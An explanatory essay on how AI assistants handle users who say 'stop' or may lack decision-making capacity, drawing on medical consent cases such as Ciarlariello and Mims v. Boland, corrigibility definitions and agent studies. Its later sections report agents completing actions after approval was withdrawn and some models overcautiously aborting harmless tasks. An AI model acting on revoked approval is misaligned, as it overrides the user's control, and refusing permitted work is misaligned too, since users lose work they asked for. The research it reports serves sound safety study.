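# How AI assistants should respond when a user withdraws an instruction or may lack decision-making capacity

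## Consent, capacity and the choice to halt, continue or escalate

*The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues, 2024) defines an AI assistant as an artificial agent with a natural-language interface that plans and takes actions for a user, in line with what the user expects. But users change their minds partway through a task, and some are confused, manic, suicidal or living with dementia when they give their instructions. Doctors, lawyers and bankers have long dealt with both problems, and their professions have rules for them. It is still unclear how far those rules apply to AI assistants.

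Suppose a woman asks her assistant to sell the index fund that holds her savings and wire the money to an account she names. After the assistant places the sell order, she writes "stop", then a few minutes later "no, carry on". Her messages have been getting harder to follow. She repeats a question the assistant has already answered, gets the year wrong, and calls the recipient first her landlord and then her nephew. By now the sale is complete and the cash is in her account, but the wire has not gone out.

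Whether a user's instruction is still in force is a separate question from whether the user can currently give or withdraw one. The two are easy to confuse, and an assistant that confuses them will respond wrongly.

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public description of how its models should behave (since revised), says that a later message replaces an earlier one from the same source if it contradicts or overrides it. So if a user orders a wire transfer, writes "stop" and then writes "carry on", the assistant should send the money. If the user may have made a mistake, the assistant should lean towards asking before it does anything costly, but OpenAI means slips such as a forgotten "not" or a misremembered detail. This guidance doesn't settle whether the user had the capacity to decide. If she was lucid when she wrote "stop" but confused when she wrote "carry on", the rule would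 lead the assistant to follow the wrong message.

### What makes consent valid, and why people can take it back

Consent is a person's voluntary and informed agreement to something done to them or for them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* adds that people consent to an act under a certain description. So if the woman agreed to the wire as a payment to her landlord, she has not agreed to send the money to a fraudster, even though she typed the fraudster's account number.

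Valid consent needs information, voluntariness and decision-making capacity. Disclosing a fact doesn't ensure that a person understands it. Even after a plain explanation, participants in clinical trials often fail to understand that they may receive a placebo, or that the trial serves science more than it serves them. Forms that list every serious risk can be so long that they hinder understanding. An assistant that pastes in a page of fees and warnings may likewise leave the user uninformed. Asking the woman to say in her own words where the money is going would be a better way to check that she understands.

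Some philosophers think consent requires only a fair explanation and a real opportunity to understand it, so a patient who doesn't bother to listen has still consented. That seems right for a careless user who clicks past a warning, but it is much less persuasive for the user at issue here, who could not have understood the warning even if she had tried.

Voluntariness means freedom from controlling pressure. The standard medical example is a kidney donor who agrees only because her family has coerced her. A surgeon can at least ask the family to leave the room, but an AI assistant has no way to know whether someone is dictating the user's messages over the phone.

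Patients can also withdraw consent. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a substantial intervention on a capable adult who refuses it is impermissible even if she repeatedly agreed to it before changing her mind, at least where no one else is in serious danger. Research participants may leave a study at any point. One argument for this rule is that a participant who could not leave would be under someone else's arbitrary control, however freely she had signed up. Another draws on the philosopher Gerald Dworkin's point that you can move house if an architect ignores your wishes, but you can't move out of your body.

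The argument from the body has less force when an index fund is at stake, but it still has some. Judith Thomson held that even touching someone's shoes against her will is a small transgression. The argument from control loses less force. If a woman could not stop an assistant that had access to her accounts, the assistant would have the kind of power over her that the right to withdraw exists to prevent.

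A patient's refusal of bodily intervention often counts even when the patient lacks the capacity or information to give valid consent. If something similar holds for money, the user needs more understanding to authorise the assistant to send her savings away than to tell it to leave her property where it is. A rule that the latest message always wins ignores this difference. That looks like a defect, although a confused "stop" can also cause someone to lose a house.

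### Capacity, and the presumption that people have it

Decision-making capacity is the ability to make a particular decision at a particular time. Gloucestershire Hospitals NHS Foundation Trust's *Simple guides Mental Capacity Act 2005* gives the example of someone who can't decide a complex financial matter but can decide what to buy at the local shop. Capacity can also change over time. In the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *AI and Mental Health Care*, contributor Holly Dubois accepts that people with serious mental illness go through periods of compromised judgment, but calls it a fallacy to infer that anyone with a diagnosis such as bipolar disorder has persistently reduced capacity.

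Capacity has to be judged for a particular decision at a particular time. The woman may be unable to weigh the sale of her savings but able to say that she wants her sister to help. If a fever or a new drug is causing her confusion, she may be able to decide about the savings too by Thursday.

The law also sets a default. In England and Wales, section 1 of the *Mental Capacity Act 2005* requires those acting under it to assume that a person has capacity unless it is established that she lacks it. They may treat her as unable to decide only after "all practicable steps" to help her decide have failed. The Act's explanatory notes suggest that these steps might include choosing a setting in which she is comfortable or involving an expert who can help her express her views. Others may then decide for her, but they must act in her best interests and first consider whether a less restrictive option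 would work as well.

The Act also rules out treating someone as incapable "merely because he makes an unwise decision". This is because capacity concerns how a person arrives at a choice (the statutory test includes whether they can understand and weigh the relevant information), and a bad result is poor evidence about that. People with capacity gamble, give fortunes to churches and lend money to relatives who are unlikely to repay it. A Jehovah's Witness may fully understand her decision to refuse a blood transfusion and die as a result. Without the rule, doctors could overturn any refusal they disagreed with. The word "merely" still allows an odd choice to be a reason to look more closely, particularly if it is out of character.

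OpenAI has moved towards a similar position. It wants its model to raise consequences that a user may have overlooked, such as later regretting an angry email, according to passages from the October 2026 Model Spec quoted in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026). The model must not treat its prediction of what she would eventually decide as a decision she has made. This is close to the English approach in putting help with the decision first and ruling out making it for her. The document describes an aim, and *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI admits its models do not yet fully follow it.

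An assistant can conclude rather little from the woman's muddled messages. She might be in the early stages of dementia, but she might also be drunk, dictating to a phone that transcribes her badly, writing in her third language, or not the account holder. The presumption of capacity applies to a person, and an assistant often can't be sure who is writing. The contradiction about the recipient is more informative than the spelling because it bears on whether she understands this particular payment, and the assistant can ask her about it.

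### Four responses, none of them free

An assistant in this position can halt (stop for good), pause (stop for a limited time), continue, or escalate by bringing in another person, such as a relative, a member of the bank's staff or the emergency services.

Stopping partway through a task has consequences, even though it feels like the safe choice. OpenAI favours inaction at one point, as the default when two of its highest-level rules conflict. The woman's fund has already been sold, so if the assistant stops now, she is out of the market, may owe tax on the gain, and may miss the completion date on a flat if that is what the money was for. Buying the fund back would be a new trade that nobody requested. OpenAI recognised the general problem in 2025, when it told its models to prepare for a sudden stop before taking irreversible steps. They should back up the current state, do dry runs,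 and record what they have done and how to reverse it. This preparation only helps if the model does it before the user asks it to stop.

Halting a conversation does a different kind of harm. If the assistant refuses and closes the chat, someone in distress loses the only party she was talking to. Dubois notes that more than half of the counties in the United States have no psychiatrist, and that people with severe panic disorder may be afraid to leave home. Continuing is also risky. The psychiatrist Arthur Kleinman, writing in the same collection, warns that a chatbot may intensify hallucinations and delusions, and he would restrict its use among people with psychotic disorders or at risk of suicide.

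Pausing is often the best of the four options before the wire is sent. Sending is the commit point, the assistant's last chance to withhold the action before it takes effect, and a pause just before it keeps both outcomes available. But deadlines pass during pauses, and a pause with no end date is effectively a halt. Frequent pauses also become less effective. OpenAI warns that asking users to confirm trivial actions could train them to approve everything automatically, so a confirmation before a large wire would no longer protect them. The company gives this as a reason for its design but offers no measurements. The concern is still plausible, since people often click through cookie banners in the same way.

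Escalation can do the most good and the most damage. A call to the nephew might protect the woman's savings or alert the man who is emptying her account. It also reveals something about her that she may have told nobody else. Mental health information is stigmatised and valuable to extortionists, and companies have handled it badly. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences cites the telehealth firm Cerebral, which improperly shared the self-assessments of 3.1 million users with advertisers. OpenAI's 2025 rules barred the assistant from contacting others on its own initiative. It could suggest what a user might say to a colleague they were having trouble with, but it could never message the colleague itself. The company reserved one form of escalation for its own staff, who may, after human review, refer a case to the police when there is an imminent threat of serious physical harm.

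In the woman's case, the drawbacks of each option suggest a sequence of steps. When she writes "stop", the assistant holds the wire and tells her plainly that the fund sale has gone through and the cash is still hers. It treats "carry on" as a new authorisation and asks who will receive the money and what it is for. If she answers clearly, the assistant makes the payment, even if it is foolish. If her answers stay contradictory, it extends the hold for a stated time and offers to help her reach someone she chooses. This approach borrows from English law's preference for the less restrictive course, though strictly that principle governs acts done for people who lack capacity, and no one has established that she does.

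### Who may correct an assistant

AI safety researchers call a system corrigible if it accepts being stopped or corrected. In that sense, a system that obeyed "stop" and then "carry on" would be behaving well. Researchers have not agreed on who does the correcting. The 2015 definition by Soares and colleagues, quoted in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), describes a system that "cooperates with what its creators regard as a corrective intervention". Holtman (2019), in *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation*, wrote of "authorized parties", which leaves open who authorises them. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, extends the definition to "developers or users".

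The extension matters because users and makers are in different positions. The original fear was that a capable machine would have an incentive to resist its makers when they tried to shut it down or change its goals. The makers could be wrong, but people weren't considering cases where they were impaired, whereas a user can be feverish at three in the morning. A user also has less authority. In OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), the company's own rules outrank the developer's instructions, which outrank the user's. If a schoolchild orders a maths tutor to ignore its instructions and give the solution, the tutor should offer another hint. The woman's "stop" is different because the money and the task are hers, and no developer has an obvious claim to continue the wire transfer against her wishes.

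Corrigibility towards the user is limited, because she can redirect or end her own task but can't rewrite the rules around it. Mowshowitz reports that the October 2026 revision moved one of those rules, the principle on controlling side effects, from OpenAI's highest level to the user level, where a user can explicitly override it. Mowshowitz regrets the change but notes an AI model's assessment that it makes no practical difference. That is probably true for most people, but a manic user who writes "stop checking with me and just do it" is waiving a safeguard when she most needs it, and her ability to waive it is in doubt. Formal models of deference, in which a machine yields to a person because it is unsure what she wants, have the same problem once her corrections become unreliable.

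### Where the comparison with medicine is weak

Most of the rules above come from clinics, where one advantage a clinician has over an assistant is being able to observe the patient. A doctor who doubts someone's capacity can watch her, test her memory, check for an infection and reassess her later. An assistant often has only text. OpenAI says the model can rely only on what is observable in the current interaction, and rarely knows the user's full situation or what outside safeguards exist. According to the 2025 Model Spec, ChatGPT cuts very long conversations down to the newest and most relevant parts, and users may not know which parts the model can see. The model could therefore lose access to a user's early request to stop.

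AI assistants may also miss what a user leaves unsaid. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences contrasts experienced clinicians, who notice guarded or evasive answers, with language models, which struggle to pick up subtle cues, a weakness that matters most for the people who are most ill. Its contributors disagree about whether AI can identify crises. Kleinman sees no evidence that it can do so effectively, whereas Daniel Barron cites research in which it detected signs of them. The collection describes earlier models, and newer ones may well read people better. Barron's observation that AI has not replicated the house call is less dated.

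A doctor's finding of incapacity also leads to a proxy, an advance directive or a best-interests decision, each with legal standing and some way to challenge it. An assistant's suspicion of incapacity triggers none of these. Human clinicians are mandated reporters of abuse and neglect, but a chatbot acting as a therapist is not.

An assistant's threshold for doubting capacity applies to everyone who uses it, while a doctor's affects only that doctor's patients. Suppose, with invented figures, that a million people ask an assistant to move their savings and one in a thousand lacks the capacity to make that decision. A detector that catches 90 per cent of these cases and wrongly flags 2 per cent of everyone else would flag 900 people who lack capacity and 19,980 who have it. About 22 of every 23 people flagged would be capable adults. Asking them one extra question about who the recipient is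 may be a reasonable burden, but freezing their accounts or messaging a relative would in practice deny the presumption of capacity to about 20,000 people.

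## A patient who says stop during a medical procedure

Courts have ruled on what doctors owe a patient who agrees to a procedure and then tells them to stop halfway through. The Supreme Court of Canada's *Ciarlariello v. Keller* (1993), which lawyers usually cite as *Ciarlariello v. Schacter*, sets out a sequence for doctors to follow. A Georgia court gave a very different answer in 1964. Both cases are relevant to AI assistants because the demand to stop came partway through the work, from someone in pain or panic.

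### The angiogram

Giovanna Ciarlariello was 49 and worked in maintenance at Mount Sinai Hospital in Toronto. On 20 December 1980 she developed a violent headache at work, and a doctor in the emergency department diagnosed bleeding from a burst aneurysm in her brain. *Le consentement aux actes médicaux et le droit à l'autodétermination* (Bélanger-Hardy, 1993) recounts the facts as the trial judge accepted them. Between 40 and 50 per cent of people with this condition died within weeks, and 67 per cent died if the bleeding returned. Surgeons needed an angiogram to locate the aneurysm before they could operate. In this test, a radiologist threads a catheter from the groin up to the arch of the aorta, injects dye into one artery after another, and takes X-rays.

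Her doctors took consent seriously. Before the first angiogram, the radiologist Marilyn Keller explained the risks, including paralysis and death, and Ciarlariello signed the consent form. But sedatives had made Ciarlariello sluggish, and she spoke mainly Italian and seemed to understand little English. Keller destroyed the form and sent her back to Mount Sinai so that staff could consult her family. The test went ahead after her daughter signed in her presence, but the results were unclear. On 26 December the headache came back, and the doctors planned a second angiogram for the 29th.

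This time the radiologist Robert Greco had examined two arteries and started on a third when Ciarlariello began to moan and cry out. She was breathing very fast and drew up her legs. Greco secured the catheter so that it would not break inside her, and Keller came in from the next room. Once Ciarlariello had her breath back, she told them she had had enough and they must stop the test. They drew the catheter partway out. She couldn't move her right hand for some minutes, though tests then found only some weakness in it. After about ten minutes Keller explained that the one remaining artery would take five minutes and asked whether they could go on. Ciarlariello said they could. The last injection set off an extremely rare reaction to the dye, which left her quadriplegic.

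She and her family sued for battery, meaning physical contact without consent, and for negligence, partly on the ground that nobody had told her the risks. She died before the appeals, and her estate pursued them.

The doctors won in all three courts, but for different reasons. The trial judge found that Ciarlariello's outburst had suspended her consent and that she had freely renewed it. The Ontario Court of Appeal treated continuing as the doctors' decision. It thought reciting the risks again to a frightened woman with poor English would have been irresponsible, and held that "legal precision must give way to medical judgment". The Supreme Court of Canada dismissed the estate's appeal in April 1993 but called that reasoning a serious error, because the decision was the patient's. The doctors had good reasons to finish, since they feared another bleed and wanted to spare her a third angiogram,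 but those reasons would not have justified the last injection if she had said no.

### Stopping, and starting again

Under Justice Cory's judgment, a doctor must first find out whether the patient has withdrawn consent, which Cory treated as a question of fact. He accepted that sedatives can make it hard to tell whether a patient is capable of withdrawing consent. He offered no test for this, but thought expert evidence would help. Bélanger-Hardy advises doctors to stop if they have the slightest doubt.

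If the patient has withdrawn consent, "the doctors must halt the process", according to the judgment quoted in *Legal Liability in Informed Consent Cases* (McGivern and Ivolgina, 2013). Cory made an exception where stopping would threaten the patient's life or cause her serious and immediate health problems.

To resume, the doctor needs the patient's informed consent again. The doctor must answer her concerns and tell her about any change in the risks, the need for the procedure, or other circumstances that might affect her decision to continue, but doesn't have to repeat every risk. In Ciarlariello's case, Keller had nothing to add because the medical witnesses thought the hyperventilation had created no new risk, and doctors had already explained the existing risks to her six times.

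Under Canadian law, doctors must ordinarily disclose what a reasonable person in the patient's position would want to know. Bélanger-Hardy notes that Cory left out the reasonable person when he described what a doctor must disclose before resuming a procedure, and she takes him to mean that the doctor must disclose whatever this particular patient would want to know. On that reading, a doctor who knows what frightened the patient has to address that fear, even if most people wouldn't share it.

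*Withdrawing consent*, advice from Medical Protection, an organisation that defends doctors, describes a case that the surgeon handles well. A man having a colonoscopy finds it extremely uncomfortable and insists that the surgeon stop, just as a suspicious lesion comes into view. Although it would have been tempting to take a biopsy first and explain afterwards, the surgeon stops and explains, and the man agrees to more sedation and a biopsy.

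Ciarlariello's second consent is the weakest part of the sequence. Bélanger-Hardy doubts that it was free, since Ciarlariello gave it on an examination table with a catheter in her groin and medical staff around her, ten minutes after a panic. Keller had asked permission to continue, which is subtly different from leaving the patient to choose. Bélanger-Hardy would have preferred the doctors to leave the room while the daughter or a social worker talked to Ciarlariello. She concedes that critics may find this idealistic and costly, and a catheter left in an artery presumably limits how long anyone can wait. But Keller could easily have put the question more neutrally.

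Canadian courts have been harder on doctors who relied on what a sedated patient told them. In a 1964 Quebec case, a young woman had refused an epidural. The anaesthetist persuaded her to have one half an hour before surgery, when she was already under the influence of drugs, and it paralysed her. The court held that her consent was invalid. In *Kelly v. Hazlett* (1976), the sedated patient herself demanded a different operation on her elbow just before surgery, and the surgeon complied. The judge thought the surgeon had to prove that sedation had probably not impaired her understanding of the basic nature of the operation. A doctor should therefore be slower to act on a sedated patient's request for a different procedure than on her request to stop.

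### The Georgia test

In *Mims v. Boland* (1964), a Georgia Court of Appeals case, a woman with a colostomy sued over a barium enema, which fills the bowel with a liquid that shows up on X-rays. She had asked to insert the tube herself because she knew the bend in her bowel, and had tried to take it from the man giving the enema, but he refused. As the barium went in, she told him "It's just killing me" and begged him and a doctor not to give her any more. By her account, she was shaking so badly that they had to hold her on the table.

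The judges found no precedent in any jurisdiction, so they wrote their own test. A patient can withdraw consent during a procedure only if her words or actions leave no room for doubt and come from "a clear and rational mind", and if it is medically feasible to stop at that point without harming her health or endangering her life. She has to prove both conditions, and she can prove the second only with medical evidence. The patient in this case proved neither. The judges thought her pleas showed pain, discomfort and disagreement about how the staff were giving the enema, which was not enough to withdraw consent.

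The judges worried that doctors might face a malpractice suit or even a criminal charge for stopping midway, and that a lower standard would expose the profession to endless harassment. In *Joiner v. Lee*, a later Georgia case, the court cited the decision as authority that treating a patient after she withdraws consent is battery.

The *Mims* test is a poor guide for a doctor in the middle of a procedure, although the judges also wanted it to regulate how doctors behave. It is a test for awarding damages, and a court can reasonably demand more proof for that than a doctor needs before pausing. Patients often ask a doctor to stop because they are in pain or frightened, but pain, fear and sedation all give the doctor grounds to doubt that their minds are clear. Ciarlariello demanded very plainly that the procedure stop, yet a defence lawyer in Georgia could still have argued that she did not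 have a clear and rational mind because she was sedated and had just been hyperventilating.

The Canadian rule risks the opposite error, because a doctor who stops at every cry will sometimes break off a test that the patient wanted to finish. For Ciarlariello, an unfinished angiogram could have meant a third one, or a delay during which the aneurysm bled again. England's Department of Health warned in its *Reference guide to consent for examination or treatment* (2009) that an apparent objection may be "a cry of pain" and that reassurance may be enough for the patient to go on. It also noted that pain, panic and shock can reduce capacity, but said that doubts about capacity should not become an excuse for ignoring distress. It still told practitioners to stop if at all possible, ask what was wrong and explain the consequences of not finishing the procedure.

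This approach treats the first "stop" as a reason to pause and a confirmed "stop" as a reason to end the procedure. It protects a patient who cried out in pain but wants to finish, while *Mims* allows the doctor to carry on until the patient makes it unmistakable that she wants to stop. British advice is less settled on patients who turn out to lack capacity. The DDU's *Adults withholding consent*, written for dentists, excludes these patients from the duty to stop at once, whereas Medical Protection advises doctors to stop if such patients are in pain or discomfort.

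### When stopping is dangerous

A doctor whose patient says stop may continue only to the nearest safe stopping point. A surgeon, for example, can't leave a wound open. Bélanger-Hardy reads Cory's exception as covering acts such as closing the wound or removing a catheter, and she insists that it gives doctors no right to finish the treatment against the patient's will. When stopping would put the patient at risk, the English guide likewise allows a practitioner to continue only "until that risk no longer applies". When Ciarlariello cried out, Greco first secured the catheter, which was an act of this kind.

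Occasionally the nearest safe stopping place is close to the end of the procedure. A surgeon who has opened the womb for a caesarean can't sensibly stop before delivering the baby. But finishing is usually more convenient, and convenience doesn't justify continuing past a safe stopping place. CMPA's *Consent* (2006), a guide from the association that defends Canadian doctors, similarly says that in emergencies where the patient can't consent, doctors may do what is immediately necessary but can't justify treatment by their own preference or convenience.

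Under *Mims*, a patient has not legally withdrawn her consent if stopping would harm her, and the judges did not say whether the doctor must stop once it is safe. Under the Canadian rule, her withdrawal is still valid, and the danger only affects how soon the doctor can act on it.

Public Health Wales' *Consent to Examination or Treatment Policy* (2026) gives clinicians more discretion when a sedated patient struggles at a crucial moment. They should pause, try to regain her cooperation and complete the procedure, perhaps with more sedation. If matters get worse and her safety is at risk, the policy recommends stopping the procedure. Continuing may be right for the last seconds of a delicate step. But more sedation takes away her ability to object, and a clinician who wants to finish will find it easy to decide that the moment is crucial.

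### A rule for an assistant

An assistant could follow the Canadian sequence with few changes. When a message could reasonably mean "stop", the assistant takes no further step in the task. If stopping at that point would do serious harm before the user can reply, it takes the smallest step that prevents the harm. It tells the user what it has and hasn't done, and asks what they want. It resumes only if the user agrees again, knowing what has changed.

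Suppose a man with epilepsy asks an AI assistant to move his repeat prescription to a cheaper online pharmacy. The assistant cancels tomorrow's delivery from his old pharmacy and fills in an order with the new one. Before it submits the order, he writes "stop, stop, this is wrong". He now has no delivery coming from either pharmacy, and people who suddenly stop taking epilepsy drugs can have dangerous seizures.

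If he has a week's supply of tablets, the danger isn't immediate and the exception doesn't apply. The assistant waits to submit the new order, because submitting it is the commit point. It tells him that it has cancelled the old delivery but hasn't yet placed the new order, and that his tablets will last a week. Then it asks what is wrong.

Now suppose he is down to his last tablet, the old pharmacy accepts changes only until five o'clock, and he has stopped replying. The assistant should reinstate the old delivery. This is equivalent to closing the wound because it puts him back where he was before the task began, and he can cancel again later. Submitting the new order would also keep him supplied, and the assistant may think it's the better deal, but he has just objected to it.

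Suppose instead he replies that he had thought the dose was wrong, now sees that it is right, and wants to go ahead. But the new pharmacy has postponed its delivery to the day after his tablets run out. The assistant must tell him this before it submits anything, though it needn't repeat the pharmacy's terms. If he was switching to save money, it should also mention any price increase, even a small one. It should then ask whether he wants the new order, the old delivery or neither. Asking "Only one step left, shall I finish?", which is close to what Keller asked, would make it easiest for him to say yes.

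The assistant could have avoided most of this by placing the new order before cancelling the old delivery. He might then have ended up with too many tablets, but he would have been safe at whatever point he stopped the assistant. An assistant can often rearrange its steps this way and a surgeon rarely can, so the assistant should need the danger exception less often.

### When "stop" is unclear

People use "stop" loosely. A user may want the assistant to stop explaining, to skip one step, or to wait while he answers the door, and abandoning the task would be a mistake in all of these cases. But the assistant can pause before it knows what he meant and then ask him, which usually takes a few seconds.

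Whether an assistant should pause depends on how likely the user is to want the task stopped and how much each mistake would harm him. Let *p* be the probability that he wants it stopped, *H* the harm of carrying on against his wishes, and *C* the cost of pausing when he wanted it to continue. Pausing is better whenever *pH* is greater than (1 − *p*)*C*. In an invented example, carrying on would lose him £5,000 and a needless pause would waste £1 of his time. The assistant should then pause even if there is only one chance in 5,000 that he wants the task stopped. If the pause would make him miss a deadline worth £500, the threshold rises to one in eleven. An assistant that carried on until it was 95 per cent sure, in the spirit of *Mims*, would be right only if a needless pause did 19 times as much harm as an unwanted continuation. That might be true at some moments in surgery, but it will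 seldom be true of a pharmacy order.

Asking the user what he meant is therefore low-risk only when he can safely wait. Ciarlariello still had a catheter inside her during those ten minutes. If the user doesn't reply, the assistant can't find out what he meant and has to decide based on how stopping would affect him. Asking also helps less when he is too frightened or confused to answer reliably. His "carry on" is then no better evidence of what he wants than his "stop" was, but obeying the "stop" usually leaves him more ways to change his mind. None of this protects him unless the software actually pauses when he tells it to, which researchers have begun to test.

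## Software agents whose approval is withdrawn during a task

An AI agent usually reads an approval at one moment and acts on it later. In between, it plans, looks things up and may hand parts of the job to other programs. It may then lack the direct control that a radiologist has over the catheter during an angiogram. Suppose the assistant that was wiring the woman's savings passes the payment to a second agent, which puts it in her bank's queue for the afternoon. If she then writes "stop", the money will still leave her account even if the assistant stops immediately, because the queued payment no longer depends on the assistant.

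A stop button doesn't reliably stop an agent's actions. In *Stop Means Stop*, Khan (2026) tested six widely used agent frameworks. In all six, depending on how the tool ran, an action could still take effect after the framework had reported the run as cancelled.

### Approvals that did not cover the action

*Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) collects 17 security advisories (notices that software makers publish about flaws in their products) for the agent products OpenClaw, Cursor and Claude Code. In each case, the product did something that a user's or operator's earlier approval did not cover. The makers have fixed all 17 flaws.

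In 12 of the 17 cases, nothing had changed between the approval and the action. Cursor showed users a command to approve but hid its arguments, which determine what the command does. Claude Code users who approved a fixed version of a plugin could instead get whatever code was on a branch with the same name. These users had consented based on a wrong or incomplete description of the action.

In the other five cases, the approval stayed in effect after something changed. In one, if someone rewrote a script after an OpenClaw user had approved it, OpenClaw would run the new contents under the old approval. In another, the operator tightened the policy while an approved action was queued, and OpenClaw ran the action anyway. Of the 17 cases, this is the closest to a user saying "stop", and the only one in which someone narrowed the permission itself.

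Thirteen of the advisories concern OpenClaw, so the collection shows that these failures happen but not how often. But the underlying design is common. LangChain, a toolkit for building agents, and OpenHands, a system for coding agents, both run an action once a person has confirmed it, without checking the approval again when the action runs.

### Whether models notice a withdrawal

Santos-Grueiro also tested five models on 18 synthetic tasks that each ended in a lasting change to a record on a test service. Under the prompt, the agent could make that change only while the owner's approval and the conditions under which it was given still held. Partway through each task, Santos-Grueiro withdrew the approval or altered something it depended on. Each model ran every task twice per condition, with a different mid-task change each time, for a total of 36 runs per condition.

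In one condition, the agent received no signal of the change. In another, it received a factual notice of the change with the result of its preparation step. In the last, it had a tool to look up the current status but had to decide for itself whether to use it. The table gives the number of runs in which the model completed the task without authority.

| Model | No signal | Notice | Status tool | Runs that checked status after the change |
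|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26 | 15 | 26 | 0 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 | 10 | 32 | 6 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 | 1 | 2 | 34 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 | 13 of 27 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 | 0 | 22 | 12 |

Fable's totals are lower because Anthropic's filter for cybersecurity misuse refused many of its runs.

The "no signal" column makes the models look worse than they are because it includes cases where the owner had withdrawn the approval itself. None of the agent's tools could reveal this, so every completion counted as unauthorised. The 14 changes that the agent could have discovered by rereading the record are a fairer test. On these, every model still went ahead without authority more than half the time, ranging from 6 of Fable's 11 answered runs to 13 of Gemma's 14.

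Notices worked well for the stronger models. In 12 of Qwen's 15 remaining failures, the model had sent the final change together with the preparation step, before any notice could arrive. An agent that sends steps together can't act on a "stop" that comes between them, even if it would otherwise comply.

The status tool helped much less, because only GPT checked it routinely. A withdrawal therefore offers little protection if the agent has to check for it, so software should show the model the user's "stop" directly. The study is limited because each synthetic task ran only once per condition and the prompt spelled out the rule, which real users seldom do.

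Models can also stop too readily. In a separate study of 54 synthetic tasks, Santos-Grueiro gave the models an explicit flag when an approval had become invalid and allowed them only to commit or abort. Qwen committed 207 of 215 flagged actions. GPT committed 4, but it also aborted all 54 of the harmless tasks. Sonnet committed no flagged actions and aborted 32 of the 54 harmless tasks. The cautious models aborted because they had no way to pause, and GPT's output cited a need to recheck the approval, which the set-up did not allow.

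Ordinary benchmarks can miss these failures. Santos-Grueiro took three retail tasks from τ-bench, a standard test of customer-service agents, and withdrew permission just before the agent's first change to the database. Four of the five models made the change in every run, and the official scorer gave them full marks because it checks only the final database. A developer comparing agents by that score could not tell which ones respect a withdrawal.

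### The check at the commit point

Santos-Grueiro's remedy is commit-time authorization. The service that makes the change, such as a bank or a ticket system, checks the approval at the commit point and goes ahead only if at least one complete and current justification covers that exact action. For a justification to be complete, the approval must still be live, the request must match what the owner approved, the facts behind the approval must still hold, any earlier steps must be finished, and that branch of the work must not have been cancelled.

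Suppose an agent prepares a request to change the status of support ticket 42, which is at version 7. The ticket's owner has given approval 3 for the change, but withdraws it after the agent prepares the request. The ticket itself hasn't changed, so a service that checks only the version number will accept the request. A service that also checks the approval will reject it, because approval 3 is no longer live. That service would also reject a request to change ticket 99 under approval 3, even if the approval were still live, because it covers only the change to ticket 42.

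A subtler failure can occur when there are several approvals. Suppose approval 3 is still live, but someone has since edited the ticket, which is now at version 8. The owner gave approval 4 for version 8 and then withdrew it. A service that checks each condition separately finds a live approval (approval 3) and an approval of version 8 (approval 4), so it allows the change even though no live approval covers version 8. The rule therefore requires a single justification that meets every condition (∃*J* ∀*s*, with *J* for a justification and *s* for a condition), whereas the faulty service checks only that each condition is met by some justification (∀*s* ∃*J*).

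An assistant can easily make the same mistake in a conversation. If a user agrees to a purchase at £80, hears that the price is now £95 and says no, the assistant can't treat her earlier "yes" and her knowledge of the new price as approval to buy at £95.

The service also has to check the approval and make the change in one indivisible step. When Santos-Grueiro had the agent's software recheck the approval just before sending its request, the recheck caught approvals the owner had already withdrawn but missed those withdrawn between the recheck and the change.

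Closing the gap is harder when one organisation keeps the approval and another makes the change. The approval service issues a single-use permit for the exact action, and the other service uses it up when it acts. The permit stays valid until it expires, even if the user withdraws approval, so the action may still happen after the user says "stop", for up to the length of the permit. Permits can be very short. In a test across two cloud machines, about 97 per cent of actions on separate records still went through with permits that lasted a tenth of a second. But the machines were in the same zone, and Santos-Grueiro did not test longer distances or service outages.

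Santos-Grueiro used Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, to prove that no unauthorised action gets through a model of this system. The proof assumes that every action passes through the check, so it does not cover an agent that can reach the money some other way.

### Twelve revoked publications

In another experiment, coding agents using OpenHands fixed two old bugs in a software project, tested the fix and published it. A release service kept separate approvals for production (the live version) and staging (a test copy). In some runs, the service withdrew the production approval without notice just after the agent had read it.

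GPT, Fable and Sonnet completed 12 runs in total in which approval was withdrawn and the publishing service checked only whether the code repository had changed. The service published all 12 times. In 12 more runs with withdrawn approval, the service also checked the approval when publishing, and it blocked all 12. With the same check, it blocked none of the 12 runs in which the approval was still valid. Qwen and Gemma rarely reached the publishing step in any condition, so their runs provide little evidence.

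The contrast between twelve and none follows from the design, since a service that never checks approvals can't refuse on those grounds. The result shows that the mechanism works in a realistic job, but doesn't measure how often people withdraw approval at such a moment. The code passed its tests in every run, authorised or not, so passing tests doesn't indicate that the work was permitted.

When the service refused them, the agents published to staging instead in 11 of the 12 runs and stopped in the other. Publishing to staging was legitimate because the release instructions named it as the fallback and it had its own approval. The same persistence would be alarming if a bank refused the woman's wire transfer and her assistant then tried to send the money by card. After a refusal, an agent should take another route only if someone has separately approved that route.

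### Users who change the task partway through

In those experiments, a service recorded the withdrawal. A user is more likely to type a message in a chat, leaving the agent to work out what the message changes. *When Users Change Their Mind* (Zou, Miao and colleagues, 2026) introduces InterruptBench to test this. The researchers took 165 tasks on realistic copies of websites, including a shop, a map and a forum, and rewrote each so that the first request was incomplete, mistaken or overloaded with detail. They let the agent work through the task once, then replayed the run and inserted the user's follow-up message 60 per cent of the way through.

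In InterruptBench, the message could add, revise or retract a requirement. Retracting a requirement drops a detail from the request but doesn't tell the agent to stop, so an agent could get a perfect score without ever having to abandon a task. The six models tested date from 2025, so the scores probably understate what current agents can do.

Zou and colleagues measured the share of tasks that each agent completed within a given number of actions after the message. When the user added a requirement, Claude Opus 4.5 had completed about 50 per cent after ten actions and 55 per cent after thirty. Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose from roughly 40 to 44 per cent, and Claude Haiku 4.5 from 33 to 38. The other three, DeepSeek-V3.1, Qwen3 and Mistral Large 3, had completed only 30, 26 and 23 per cent after thirty actions. Most of the adjustment happened within the first ten actions, and agents that had not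 adapted by then rarely succeeded later.

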